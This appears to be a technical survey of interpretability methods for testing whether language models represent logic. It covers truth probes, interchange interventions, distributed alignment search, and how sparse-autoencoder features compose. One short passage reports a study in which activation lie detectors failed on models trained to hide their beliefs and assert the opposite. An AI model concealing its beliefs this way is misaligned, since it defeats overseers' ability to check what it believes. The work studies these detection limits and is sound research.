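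As a control, the probes were trained on statements about animals using Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROCs were 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. With the trained weights, all four probes reached 1.0. This is good evidence that the probes detect something the model learned in training. But the control covers only one model and one topic, and it doesn't test transfer to negated statements.

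The control also shows that the success criterion is too lenient, because two of the four probes would have met it on a network with random weights. An AUROC of 0.58 means the probe ranks a false statement above a true one 42% of the time. A better threshold would be a score that random-weight networks rarely reach on the same transfer test, estimated from enough repetitions. The steady rise in the table is still suggestive, because random fluctuations would be unlikely to follow model capability so closely.

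AUROC is also limited as a test of logic because it ignores the threshold at which the probe switches from "false" to "true". Suppose a probe scores true negated statements 0.4 and false ones 0.3. Its AUROC on these statements is 1, but with the usual threshold of 0.5 it labels them all false. Even if it correctly labels "Bhopal is in Peru" false, it also labels "Bhopal is not in Peru" false. Testers should therefore also report how often a statement and its negation receive opposite labels.

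### Conjunction, disjunction and counting

Bao and colleagues trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the affirmative ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. The probes did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for animals, chemical symbols and translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret.

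A probe could pass this test without distinguishing "and" from "or" at all:

| Number of true parts | "p and q" | "p or q" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | True | True |
| 1 | False | True |
| 0 | False | False |

Suppose the probe's score depends only on how many parts are true. Every true conjunction has more true parts than any false one, and the same holds for disjunctions, so the AUROC is 1 for each connective. Averaging the vectors of the two parts would be enough to produce such a score, with no representation of the connective.

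Counting true parts could also explain why conjunctions were easier. Bao and colleagues adapted their statements from Bürger and colleagues, who give the example of a city that is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam. At most one part can be true, so a true disjunction of this kind has only one more true part than a false one. A true conjunction can have two more true parts than a false one, which makes them easier to separate. To rule out this explanation, a test should use the same threshold for both connectives and focus on the middle row of the table, where one part is true and the other false.

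### Newer models and stronger checks

Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis about capability is untested on more advanced models. Two studies from 2026 cover a wider range of models, though their research questions differ somewhat.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes with three possible verdicts (true, false and neither) on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" were consistent with each other. In the logic they adopt, "Given x, P" has the same value as P unless x is false, in which case the conditional is neither true nor false. It therefore can't be more likely to be true than P. The measured probabilities were rarely perfectly consistent, but the median adjustment needed to make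 them consistent was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

This coherence comes partly from the training. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for conditionals on labels from the same logic, so any accurate probe would be nearly coherent. They also selected pairs in which the probe didn't classify x as false, so the check hardly covers the one case where the conditional and P should differ. The result shows that a trained probe can recover roughly coherent probabilities, which is weaker than showing that a probe trained on simple statements transfers to compound ones.

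*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors, including two activation probes, worked better on more capable models. This fits the trend in the Llama results. But the activation probes did much worse on 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs and assert the opposite. A detector that read each model's beliefs directly should have worked on these too. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

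### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation works like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The verdicts should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The verdicts should obey the laws of logic and probability. They should also stay the same under rewording, for example from "the cup is to the right of the dog" to "the dog is to the left of the cup".
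- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation to produce its output, which researchers test by changing the representation.

Coherence is attractive because testers can check it without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is too weak, because many properties other than truth satisfy it, such as truth in some other possible world.

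Logical consistency is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. A probe that consistently followed the wrong row of a truth table would still obey every law of propositional logic. With 100 independent simple statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ coherent assignments of truth values, and only one is correct. Testing more kinds of compound statement can't reduce the number of coherent assignments.

Compound statements do rule out some things a probe might track instead of truth. If 60% of people believe p and 60% believe q, as few as 20% may believe both. A probe for majority opinion would then accept p and q separately but reject their conjunction. The test would not rule out a probe that tracks the beliefs of one consistent person or fictional character.

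Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because testers must measure it on settled facts, where true statements are also widely accepted or easy to look up. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture a mixture of truth and common belief. They also leave open whether the models use the directions the probes find.

### Coherence without commitment

A model can also avoid contradictions by never committing itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measured this in the outputs of four small models. They asked whether some premises entail a conclusion φ, and separately whether they entail its negation ¬φ. If p is the probability of answering yes, the violation is

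max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1)

A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to both a statement and its negation has a violation of 0.8. One that assigns 0.3 to both has no violation, but it gives neither answer a high probability. Mohammad and Hasan also report the sum p(φ) + p(¬φ) as a commitment score, along with coverage, the share of problems on which the model favours one answer clearly enough. On 204 logic problems, Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of only 0.025 but a coverage of 7.4%, or about 15 problems. TinyLlama-1.1B had a coverage of 79.4% but some violation on every problem.

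Low commitment is correct when the premises entail neither φ nor ¬φ, because "no" is then the right answer to both questions. The test set includes such problems, so coverage needs to be compared with the number of problems that have a definite answer. A commitment score of 1 can also mislead, since a model that gives 0.5 to both φ and ¬φ gets that score without a clear answer.

The formula needs a small change for truth probes because a factual statement and its negation can't both be false. Their probabilities should add up to exactly 1, so a sum of 0.6 is as wrong as a sum of 1.4. The first term of the CCS loss already penalises both errors. But a probe can meet this constraint, and give only probabilities of 0 or 1, without detecting truth. For example, a probe that detects only the word "not" could give 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one.

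### A result that would single out truth

To separate truth from its rivals, a test needs statements on which they give different verdicts. This table shows what a probe would do on each kind of statement, depending on what it detects, if half the statements of each kind are true:

| The probe detects | Affirmative | Negated | "And" or "or" with one true part | Randomly assigned facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
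| Truth | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Polarity | Chance | Chance | Same verdict for both | Chance |
| Associated words | Correct | Reversed | Same verdict for both | Chance |
| General plausibility | Mostly correct | Mostly correct | Could be correct | Chance |

The last column is needed because a probe that detects only plausibility could pass all the other tests. The tester writes short stories and flips a coin to decide each fact, for example whether a box is in the kitchen and not the hall, or in the hall and not the kitchen. Both versions are equally plausible and contain the same words, and whether "The box is in the kitchen" is true depends only on the story.

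If one probe with one threshold classified statements correctly in all four columns, that would be strong evidence for a representation of truth rather than polarity or plausibility. The training set should include both affirmative and negated statements about some of the subjects, because affirmative statements alone can't separate the two directions that Bürger and colleagues found. The compound statements, the stories and the remaining subjects should appear only in the test. The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights.

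A failure would be harder to interpret, because the probe might be reading the wrong layer. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes for more complex statements work better at later layers, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. A model might evaluate "p" and "q" at one layer and "p and q" several layers later, so a probe fixed at the earlier layer would miss the truth value of "p and q". The tester can try several layers, but should choose among them using statements that don't appear in the final test.

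## Interventions that test for a logical algorithm

Even a probe that classified every statement correctly would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. To test this, researchers first write a hypothesis about the steps of the computation as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. They then change part of a representation while the model is running and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This kind of test can distinguish even logically equivalent formulas.

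### Two algorithms with the same truth table

Suppose algorithm A computes (p∧q)∨r by storing p∧q in an inner variable and then combining it with r. Algorithm B computes (p∨r)∧(q∨r) and stores p∨r in its inner variable. The two formulas are equivalent by the distributive law, so A and B give the same output on all eight inputs.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on the source and note the value of the inner variable. Then we run it on the base, replace the inner variable with the value from the source, and let the algorithm finish. With (1,1,1) as the base and (0,1,0) as the source, the results are:

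| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Inner variable | p∧q | p∨r |
| Value for the base | 1 | 1 |
| Value for the source | 0 | 0 |
| Last step after the swap | 0 ∨ r = 0 ∨ 1 | 0 ∧ (q∨r) = 0 ∧ 1 |
| Output | 1 | 0 |

To test a network, we do the same with its activations. We record the part of the source's representation that supposedly stores the inner variable, copy it into the run on the base, and run the later layers. An output of 1 fits A, and 0 fits B.

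Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Eight inputs give 64 pairs of base and source, and A and B predict the same output for 44 of them. If part of a network behaves exactly like A's inner variable, it will therefore score 69% when we test it against B. A fair comparison should report IIA on the 20 pairs where their predictions differ.

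These tests are based on causal abstraction, a general relation that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables preserves the effects of interventions. Intervening on the network and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. This is the same condition as in the homomorphism equation, with interventions in place of grammatical rules. In practice, researchers test only the values that actual inputs produce.

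### Distributed alignment search

A network can mix several variables in the same neurons. Suppose a network uses algorithm A but stores the two numbers a + r and a − r, where a is the value of p∧q. The base input (1,1,1) produces the vector (2, 0), and the source input (0,1,0) produces (0, 0). If we copy the first number from the source into the base, the vector becomes (0, 0). The later layers treat this as a = 0 and r = 0, so the output is 0. On this pair the network seems to use B, because the swap changed r as well as a.

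Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others developed, looks for coordinates that separate the variables:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Apply an invertible alignment map φ to the base vector and the source vector.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source.
4. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish.
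5. Repeat this for many pairs, adjusting φ by gradient descent so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure the IIA on pairs left out of the training.

In the example, φ can replace the two numbers with half their sum and half their difference, which gives (a, r). The base becomes (1, 1) and the source (0, 0), so swapping in the source's a gives (0, 1). The inverse of φ turns this into (1, −1), and the network outputs 1, as A predicts. The original version of DAS requires φ to be an orthogonal matrix, which would give the same two values multiplied by √2.

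### An early test on entailment and negation

Before DAS, researchers swapped whole vectors. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied how BERT handles the way "not" reverses entailment. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". They made 2,678 examples by replacing one noun in a sentence with a more general or more specific one, 1,202 of which contained "not". For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse doesn't hold.

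After training on a standard set of entailment examples, BERT was right on 94.4% of examples without "not" but only 2.2% of examples with it, so it almost always answered as if "not" were absent. The standard set had hardly any examples with negation in both sentences. After further training on negated examples, BERT reached 90.0% accuracy on negated sentences whose replaced nouns had not appeared in that training.

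Geiger and colleagues then asked whether BERT had learned a particular algorithm. The algorithm stores which of the two nouns is more general in a single inner variable, and reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not". Probes could recover the variable at 34 of the 36 places tested, so probing hardly narrowed down where BERT might use it. The researchers therefore picked one promising place, the vector for the replaced noun in the second sentence at layer 3, and swapped it between every pair of examples, for about 7 million swaps.

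They next searched for sets of examples within which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicts. The four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

That rules out pure chance, but chance is a weak baseline, since a trained network's responses to swaps will follow some pattern whatever it computes. The largest set is also less than 4% of the data, and the researchers found it after seeing the results. Geiger and colleagues claim only that BERT "partially embeds" the algorithm, and note that their search could have missed larger sets. DAS removes some of these limits by searching for the relevant part of a vector, but that search introduces another problem.

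### Why an unrestricted alignment map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, DAS has a perfect solution for every algorithm that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** This is true of text and digital images.
- **Input-injectivity.** Different inputs have different vectors at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers with random weights, and the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues supports it for trained language models.
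- **Output-surjectivity.** At every layer, each possible answer has some vector from which the later layers produce it.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

Algorithms A and B show how the proof works. We read the eight inputs as binary numbers from 0 to 7, so (1,1,1) is 7 and (0,1,0) is 2. Since each input has its own vector, φ can map the vector for input k to the coordinates (k, k), with the first coordinate assigned to the inner variable and the second left over. The first coordinate identifies the input, so it also determines the value of p∧q or p∨r.

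If we swap the first coordinate with 7 as the base and 2 as the source, we get (2, 7). No input has these coordinates, so the inverse of φ may send them to any vector that isn't already in use. We choose a vector from which the later layers output 1 to match A, or 0 to match B. Output-surjectivity guarantees that both kinds of vector exist. Eight of the 64 possible pairs of coordinates belong to actual inputs, and we can treat the other 56 the same way. Both algorithms then have an IIA of 100% on the same network.

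The argument also works for a countably infinite set of inputs, because a continuum of vectors leads to each answer. But the map is a lookup table that stores the result of every swap in advance. Unrestricted operators make the homomorphism equation trivial in much the same way.

Injectivity is essential here. Suppose a layer keeps only p∧q and r. The inputs (1,0,0) and (0,0,0) then share the vector (0, 0), but B's inner variable, p∨r, is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The fibre condition fails, so no alignment map, however complex, can recover that variable from the layer. We can therefore rule out some algorithms when a network discards information. Language models discard almost nothing in this strict sense, so we can't rule out algorithms for them this way.

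### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of alignment map: orthogonal matrices, reversible neural networks of adjustable size, and maps that swap individual neurons.

One experiment used indirect object identification, in which a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's inner variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, which determines the name to output. The models were open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a reversible network as the alignment map, the IIA was 100% at every model size, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

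A model that can't do the task can still get a perfect score because the alignment map φ can, in effect, learn the task instead. Every test case includes a swap, after which the inverse of φ determines which vector the later layers receive, and that vector can lead to the right answer.

The second task, hierarchical equality, is closer to logic. The input consists of four short vectors, and the answer is "true" if the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks with three hidden layers on this task. With orthogonal maps, the IIA for an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network had already combined them by then. With reversible networks as the maps, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network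 stores the variables. The IIA was over 80% even for networks with random weights.

Low scores can also mislead. Another algorithm for this task stores a copy of the first vector. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the alignment map fitted over 99% of them. The map was therefore probably too small to memorise the larger set, so its low score doesn't show that the networks lacked the information.

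The third task resembles the choice between A and B. Let p, q and r each say whether two vectors are equal. The correct output is the value of (p∧q)∨(q∧r), which is equivalent to q∧(p∨r). Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the inner variables of one of these formulas in their second layer, so they knew which algorithm DAS should find. With orthogonal maps, the scores in that layer were:

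| Formula the network was trained to use | IIA for (p∧q)∨(q∧r) | IIA for q∧(p∨r) |
|---|---|---|
| (p∧q)∨(q∧r) | About 100% | About 75% |
| q∧(p∨r) | About 65% | About 100% |

When the alignment maps were reversible networks, both formulas scored close to 100% on both kinds of network. These results are good evidence that interventions can distinguish equivalent formulas inside a network if the alignment map is simple enough. The test was easy for a simple map, however, because training had placed each variable in a fixed group of neurons.

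### Which alignment maps to allow

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, reporting that no pretrained large language model is known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear codes. It also connects the choice of map to the broader question of which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

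Part of this disagreement is about the word "linear". Sutter and colleagues cite the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, as a non-linear feature. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes such features as linear but multidimensional. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map that gives the variable two coordinates can swap one day for another.

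The lack of known non-linear cases is weak evidence, because most researchers have searched with linear tools. In Sutter and colleagues' third task, a network could compute the answer as q∧(p∨r) or as (p∧q)∨(q∧r). When they tested ordinary networks, which they had not trained to use either formula, orthogonal maps favoured q∧(p∨r), especially in later layers. Non-linear maps built from small reversible networks instead fitted (p∧q)∨(q∧r) almost perfectly and never fully fitted q∧(p∨r) in the second layer. The researchers hypothesise that the ordinary networks used (p∧q)∨(q∧r) all along but came to encode its variables non-linearly during training. If so, considering only linear maps would have led them to select the wrong formula.

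A tester can avoid choosing one class of alignment map by reporting the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for maps of increasing complexity. The largest Pythia model began to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. Eight-layer maps had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only as training went on, and the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. These results are more informative together than any single score, because they show that the task became easier to read from the model as it learned. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify how much complexity, and researchers never settled the same argument about probes.

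Testing on new names separates trained from untrained models more sharply. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the reversible network no longer worked on the model with random weights. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and a linear map scored fairly high.

New inputs aren't always enough, however. In the equality task, networks with random weights scored over 80% even though the test vectors were new random numbers. The alignment map had probably learned a general rule for comparing vectors and applied it to the input information that survives in the hidden layer. The test inputs should therefore differ systematically from the training inputs, for example by using new names, new sentence structures or deeper nesting.

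The test also needs a control network with random weights, because even DAS with linear maps sometimes scores above chance on such a network. The control should have the same architecture as the model under study, and both should be tested with the same inputs and the same data for training the map. This control can't exclude every false positive, since training may make a variable easier to extract without making the model use it. A rival algorithm with the same truth table is a useful second control. If q∧(p∨r) scores as high as (p∧q)∨(q∧r), the test has not identified the formula, regardless of the random network's score.

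### A direction that works but isn't normally used

Linear maps can also produce another kind of false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap along some direction changes the output as predicted, although the network doesn't use that direction to compute its answer. This happens when the direction combines two parts of the representation. One part correlates with the variable but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on ordinary inputs, but it would affect the output if pushed to an unusual value.

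For example, suppose a network represents each statement as a vector of three numbers, (u, v, w). Both u and w are 1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false, and v is always 0. The later layers ignore u and output "yes" if w + 3v is above zero. The network therefore produces only two vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), and its answer depends on w.

An intervention can replace the base's component along the direction halfway between the u and v axes with the source's. If the base is false and the source is true, this changes (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). Then w + 3v is 2, so the output changes to "yes", as it should if the direction stored the statement's truth value. The reverse swap gives (0, −1, 1) and changes "yes" to "no". The IIA is 100%, even though w never changes. Swapping u alone doesn't change the output because the later layers ignore u, and swapping v alone doesn't change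 it because v is 0 in both vectors.

Zhengxuan Wu and others replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. They also argued that the explanations DAS finds are useful because they let researchers predict and control what the model does. (Geiger is an author of both the original paper and the reply.)

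Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. Someone who only wants to change the model's answers can use the halfway direction in the example, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answers on ordinary inputs. Testing whether a representation preserves logic has the second aim. The tester should therefore also check, as Cao and Wang's protocol does, that the altered vectors resemble ones the network actually produces, a check that the vector (0, 1, −1) fails.

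### Several algorithms in the same network

Even without rotations or a trained alignment map, more than one algorithm can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR ("exactly one of p and q"). They tested two algorithms for XOR against every group of neurons and found 159 ways of matching an algorithm's inner variables to neurons that gave an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

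When they repeated this with other networks and more algorithms, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. The number of matches fell when a single network had to compute several logic gates at once, though adding gates beyond the fourth made no clear difference.

Some of these matches may not actually conflict. If a network computes p∧q in one layer and copies it to the next, an algorithm's variable for p∧q can be matched to either layer, and both matches describe the same computation. Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible because they place the algorithm in different parts of the network. But two matches do conflict if they assign different inner variables to the same neuron.

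XOR is also a weak test. With two atoms there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, ignoring noise, and many algorithms can predict the right output for all of them. Extra outputs give each algorithm more chances to fail, which may be why training on several gates reduced the number of matches. A test for logic in a language model should therefore use formulas with more atoms and check several outputs after each swap. Nobody can search a large model exhaustively, so it is unknown whether such a test would leave only one matching algorithm.

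Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an algorithm. They also question whether there must be a single correct explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. The comparison only partly fits A and B, which give the same output on ordinary inputs but predict different results for 20 of the 64 swaps. An experiment can therefore decide between them once the tester has fixed which part of the network to swap.

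### What a passed test supports

Suppose a linear map picks out a part of a language model's representation that behaves like p∧q when the model evaluates (p∧q)∨r. Suppose also that the map works on new sentences, fails on a model with random weights, and produces realistic vectors, and that the best map for B's inner variable does clearly worse. The tester can then conclude that, on sentences of this kind, the model uses that part of the representation roughly as A uses p∧q, although an untested algorithm might still fit better.

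This conclusion is more specific than any the model's answers could support, but it doesn't mean that the model represents equivalent formulas in the same way. A model might use algorithm A for (p∧q)∨r and algorithm B for (p∨r)∧(q∨r), in which case the two formulas would have no shared code at the layers where the inner variables appear.

Passing the test for one formula also doesn't show that the model has a general operation for "and". A network could compute p∧q with one mechanism and s∧t with an unrelated one, and each would pass its own swap test. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was about this kind of network. To test for a shared operation, researchers could train the alignment map on one set of statements and then swap between different conjunctions. For example, they could take the part that stores the truth value of "the door is locked and the alarm is on" and insert it where the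 model stores the truth value of "the window is open and the heater is off". If the later layers treated the inserted value correctly for many such pairs, the model would have a common code for the results of conjunctions. To show that it also computes them in a common way, the researchers would have to swap the truth values of the individual parts and check that the conjunction's value changes as the truth table requires.

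## Whether sparse features and circuits compose

An interchange intervention requires a hypothesis about which variables a model computes. Researchers who study large language models often don't have one, so they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find candidate features and then explain a model's answer by listing the active ones. Such a list explains the answer only if someone who knows what each feature does can work out what several of them do together.

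### Sums of features and sums of effects

An SAE reconstructs a representation by adding features together, so removing two features changes the reconstruction by the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. But later layers are nonlinear, so the effects on the output may not add up.

Suppose a model's score for some answer is 0 without features 1 and 2, 2 with only feature 1, 3 with only feature 2, and 9 with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 5. The missing 4 is the interaction:

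9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much such interactions matter among each prompt's 16 most active features at one layer and position. They removed random subsets of these features and left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a score, such as how strongly the model's output favored the correct form of a verb.

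They did this for 384 subsets per prompt, fitted an additive rule to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. The rule gives each feature a fixed effect and adds up the effects of the remaining features. The "additivity residual" is the share of the variation in the score that the rule fails to predict. It would be zero if the later layers acted on these vectors as a linear function plus a constant.

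Across six behaviours in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

But separate effects can fail to predict a joint effect even when the residual is small. In the example above, the additive rule that best fits all four cases starts at −1 and gives the features effects of 4 and 5, because each does more when the other is present. The rule predicts −1, 3, 4 and 8, each off by 1, and leaves a residual of about 0.09, which is close to the highest median Ma and colleagues found. Yet someone who tested each feature alone would have predicted 5 instead of 9.

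To check whether the SAE's choice of features matters, Ma and colleagues also split the same part of each vector along randomly rotated directions. The SAE's features had a lower residual in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the residual for subject–verb agreement was 0.022 with the SAE's features and 0.120 with the rotated directions, but for comparing numbers the two were almost equal (0.065 and 0.066). The comparison may favour the SAE. A rotated part can contain features at negative strengths, which the SAE never produces, so the later layers may have received less realistic vectors.

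Additivity held less well at early layers, where the median residuals for three behaviours were between 0.11 and 0.28. It held even less well for steering, in which researchers add features to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and measured how combinations of them affected accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive rule left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. A direction added at layer 12 changes the vectors that reach the other 15 steered layers, so the directions can interact at many points.

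A model can also compose features without adding their effects. If later layers compute "p and q" from a feature for p and a feature for q, the score rises only when both are present, and the residual is 1/3. For "exactly one of p and q", the residual is 1, the worst possible value, even though the model follows an exact rule. A model that reasons with its features should therefore have interactions between them. The homomorphism equation requires only that the same operation apply whenever the same kinds of parts combine. Ma and colleagues fitted a new rule for every prompt, so we can't tell from their results whether the interactions stay the same across prompts.

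### Which features stay active when a phrase grows

An SAE's decoder, which turns features back into a vector, is linear, but its encoder, which determines which features are active, is not. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether sets of active features combine in the simplest way. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate every feature that "shovel" does, plus others for "yellow".

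They first tried this on artificial vectors whose parts they knew. They chose up to 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space, as close to perpendicular as they could make them. Each training vector was the sum of a random selection of these directions. After training an SAE on the vectors, they gave it two directions separately and then their sum. They compared the features active for the sum with the features active for either direction alone. The overlap scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. A larger version with up to 5,000 directions also gave high scores once the SAE had enough features.

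An SAE can therefore pass this test when the vectors are sums of independent parts. But in one version of the test, some SAEs that were far too small for the task also scored well. Bolik and colleagues suggest that these SAEs passed falsely, as any constant representation would, because they gave many inputs the same coarse set of features.

Real models did much worse. Bolik and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B, comparing sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that had one to five adjectives before the noun. They looked only at the features active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of these, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

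Some of the lost features may not represent the meaning of "shovel". A feature for "the word right after 'a'" should switch off when "yellow" comes between "a" and "shovel", so the figures probably overstate how much of the noun's meaning disappears. Some SAEs also keep the same number of features active at each position, so they can't pass this test because any new feature must replace an old one.

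In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. When these features were missing from the noun, about 80% had values near zero there, rather than the strongly negative values that would suggest active suppression. The model may have already used the information, or the information may still be present in a form that this SAE no longer detects. A list that records each feature only as on or off can't distinguish these cases.

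### Feature absorption as a failure of implication

Every pig is a mammal, so a feature for mammals should be active whenever a feature for pigs is. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how training can work against this. If A implies B, an SAE often learns one feature for A and another for "B except A". This is called feature absorption, because the specific feature takes over part of what the general one would represent.

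For example, suppose a model represents a pig as the sum of a mammal direction and a pig direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction must activate both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If its pig feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone produces the same vector at a strength of √2 (about 1.41). SAE training usually penalises either the total strength or the number of active features, and both penalties favour the second solution. The mammal feature must then stay off for pigs, or the SAE would add the mammal direction twice.

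The reconstruction is perfect either way, so reconstruction error can't reveal the problem. The features "pig" and "mammal except pig" are never active together, so someone who inferred logical relations from them would conclude that "pig" and "mammal" exclude each other, when "pig" implies "mammal".

Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption using spelling, where every word has a known right answer. They identify the main features for each first letter, then look for words on which those features fail to capture the letter fully and other features compensate. For example, a "starts with S" feature might activate on 95% of words that start with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. The measure also counts partial absorption and cases in which several features compensate together.

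They compared seven types of SAE with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each. Larger dictionaries had more absorption in six types, but only slightly more in the seventh, Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, and each must reconstruct the representation without help from the larger ones. The smallest has little room for a pig feature, so its mammal feature has to cover pigs. The nested training makes reconstruction slightly worse.

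*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) enforces the implication directly. A feature can have a parent, and the SAE sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active. If "mammal" is the parent of "pig", then "pig" can never be active without it. Cao and colleagues report that their SAEs match or beat the best earlier designs on absorption at many sizes. But the rule would also hold if the SAE had been trained on a model with random weights, so it isn't evidence that the language model represents pigs as mammals.

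They also found that this rule is too weak to identify real implications. One of their features was active on 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet many unrelated features were active only when it was. Tautologies cause the same problem in logic, because every statement entails them. In another case, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for politics looked like its child.

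Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction d* that best detects the child's concept, then compute

min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the two features' dictionary directions. The score is high only if both directions contribute to representing the child's concept. It was high for two genuine children of the time feature and much lower for the politics feature.

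Absorption could also explain why "shovel" features disappear after "yellow", if a feature for yellow shovels replaces them. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because they found similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs. But all their Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma 3 models, and their other SAE types were for other models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE type from that of the model.

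### Validating a circuit step by step

A circuit explanation describes a sequence of operations. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues set out axioms that such an explanation should satisfy at each step. They divide the network into components t₁, t₂ and so on, and the explanation into matching steps h₁, h₂ and so on. A function αᵢ translates the network's activations after component i into the explanation's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations.

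| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state after component i, and the explanation's state after its first i steps |
| Component equivalence | The network's translated state after component i, and the result of applying only step hᵢ to its translated state just before |
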